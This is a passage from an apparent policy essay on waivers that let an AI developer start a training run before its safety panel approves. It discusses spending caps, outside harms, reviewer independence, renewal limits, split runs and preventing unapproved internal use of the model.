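| 50% | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | −48 | −96 | −48 |

A late decision often means that the reviewers have found something, which is a reason to keep the cap even though it halves the expected gain when refusal is unlikely, as in the second row. Suppose the delay raises the chance of refusal from 20% to 70%. Another four weeks of training would then have an expected loss of $22 million ($48 million minus $70 million). The company should ignore the $100 million it has already spent when deciding whether to continue, because spending more won't recover it.

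When spending reaches the cap, the company must stop and redo this calculation with what it has learned. The cap also limits how much money depends on the panel's answer, which matters even when the calculation favors continuing.

Stopping costs money, since the machines may sit idle for a month. The company could use them for approved work, or help the panel decide sooner. The UK MOD recommends accepting risks one by one as evidence arrives, which spreads out the reviewers' work. A panel reviewing an AI training run could settle the security questions in the first week and leave the capability forecasts for later.

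### The missing term

The formula doesn't count effects on people outside the company. At a 20% chance of refusal, the expected gain is $108 million whether the weights are secure or on a server that anyone can reach. If the company weakened security by leaving out the monitoring, and this saved $2 million a week, its expected gain would rise by $8 million to $116 million.

The company's calculation is incomplete because it leaves out harm to others. If the early start carried a 1 in 400 chance of a theft that caused $50 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $125 million, more than the whole gain. But adding this harm to the calculation would still be a bad rule for granting waivers, because the company would be weighing its own profit against strangers' losses, and a more lucrative model could justify more danger.

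It is better to check first whether the safety conditions are met, yes or no, and to calculate the expected gain only if they are. That figure should not appear in anything the chief safety officer receives.

### Keeping the reviewers independent

Even a well-written waiver could become a promise of approval if the panel feels pressure not to waste money already spent, as critics suspect happened at Flamanville. The company can forbid the panel to consider that spending, as the NRC's rule does for early foundations. The panel should give written reasons that concern only safety.

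A rule that limits what reviewers are told about a run's cost can't keep them unaware of it. They will know that the run has started, because its checkpoints supply some of their evidence, and anyone in the industry can estimate the cost. Their pay and careers therefore matter more than what they are told. Panel members should not report to the head of research, and their bonuses should not depend on a release. Outside members should receive the same fee however they vote.

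NIST defines an independent assessor as someone free from any actual or perceived conflict of interest in developing, running or managing the system. By that standard, an employee who holds a lot of the company's shares is not independent. Few AI developers could therefore fill a panel from their own staff, which is a strong reason to include outsiders with a vote.

The company can also make a refusal easier to accept by charging the full $100 million to its budget on the day the run begins. A refusal would then leave the forecast unchanged, and an approval would improve it. This is only bookkeeping, but managers defend their budgets, and a manager who has already recorded the loss has less reason to lobby the panel.

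Test results also need protection, because a team under pressure could repeat a test until it passed and submit only the last attempt. The panel should therefore see every result from Model B, including the failures. Similarly, when federal assessors retest a system after repairs, they add the new findings without changing the original ones.

Over several years, the company could compare how often the panel refuses runs that started early with how often it refuses runs that waited. A much lower refusal rate for early starts would be a warning sign, though not proof, because the company will tend to start early on the runs it expects to pass.

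### Renewals and split runs

If the waiver expires before the panel decides, the company will want another. NASA's repeated launch waivers show how easily renewal becomes routine. The company should allow one renewal at most, signed by the board of directors. Requiring a new signature matches federal practice, in which an official who reauthorizes a system signs an updated decision based on its current risk. The renewal request should explain why the review is late and what the run has revealed so far. Everything spent under the first waiver should count towards the new cap.

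A ban on renewals would be simpler and suit a company whose reviews usually finish on time. But it might push the panel to rush its decision before the waiver expires, so allowing one renewal that is difficult to get is probably safer.

A team could also avoid the cap by splitting a run into parts. It might describe one $300 million run as three $100 million projects, or run a "small trial" and later continue training from its final checkpoint. Each application would look modest, and different people might sign them.

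All spending that contributes to the same final model should fall under one cap, however the team labels the parts of the work. This includes the cost of any earlier checkpoint the team plans to reuse. In the federal authorization process, the authorizing official, not the system's owner, decides where one system ends and another begins. The chief safety officer should likewise decide where one training run ends and another begins.

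The company also needs to limit the total amount at risk across all its open waivers. Five unrelated runs at $100 million each would put $500 million at risk, and a panel that could easily refuse one of them might hesitate if the company's finances depended on several. NIST has officials report their decisions to senior managers so that those managers can consider each one in the context of the whole organization's risk.

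### Using the model before approval

Engineers might ask a half-trained model to find bugs or write training data, which would be internal deployment without approval. The temptation will be greatest after safety sign-off is refused, when the company has paid for a capable model but must delete it within 30 days.

The company cannot count on its ordinary rules to prevent this. Ziosi and colleagues cite some researchers who suggest that developers may largely lack internal governance for such decisions. The waiver should therefore set its own restrictions, and software should enforce them. Only the testing system should be able to send the model questions, and it should be able to run only the scheduled tests. Only a few named people should be able to start those tests, and someone outside the project should read the access logs each week.

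Safety researchers may want to study the model's behavior beyond the scheduled tests, and that work could help the panel. They should first have to add it to the schedule with the chief safety officer's agreement, because most of the company could claim a general exception for "research".

The penalty for unauthorized use of the model has to exceed what the company gains from it. Losing the early-start privilege for the next large run would work better than a fine, because the company would lose weeks it values at $40 million each. The penalty should apply even if the panel later approves the model, since staff would otherwise treat approval as forgiveness. An employee who reports unauthorized use also needs protection from dismissal and a way to reach the outside evaluators directly, because the managers who would normally receive the report may be the ones using the model.
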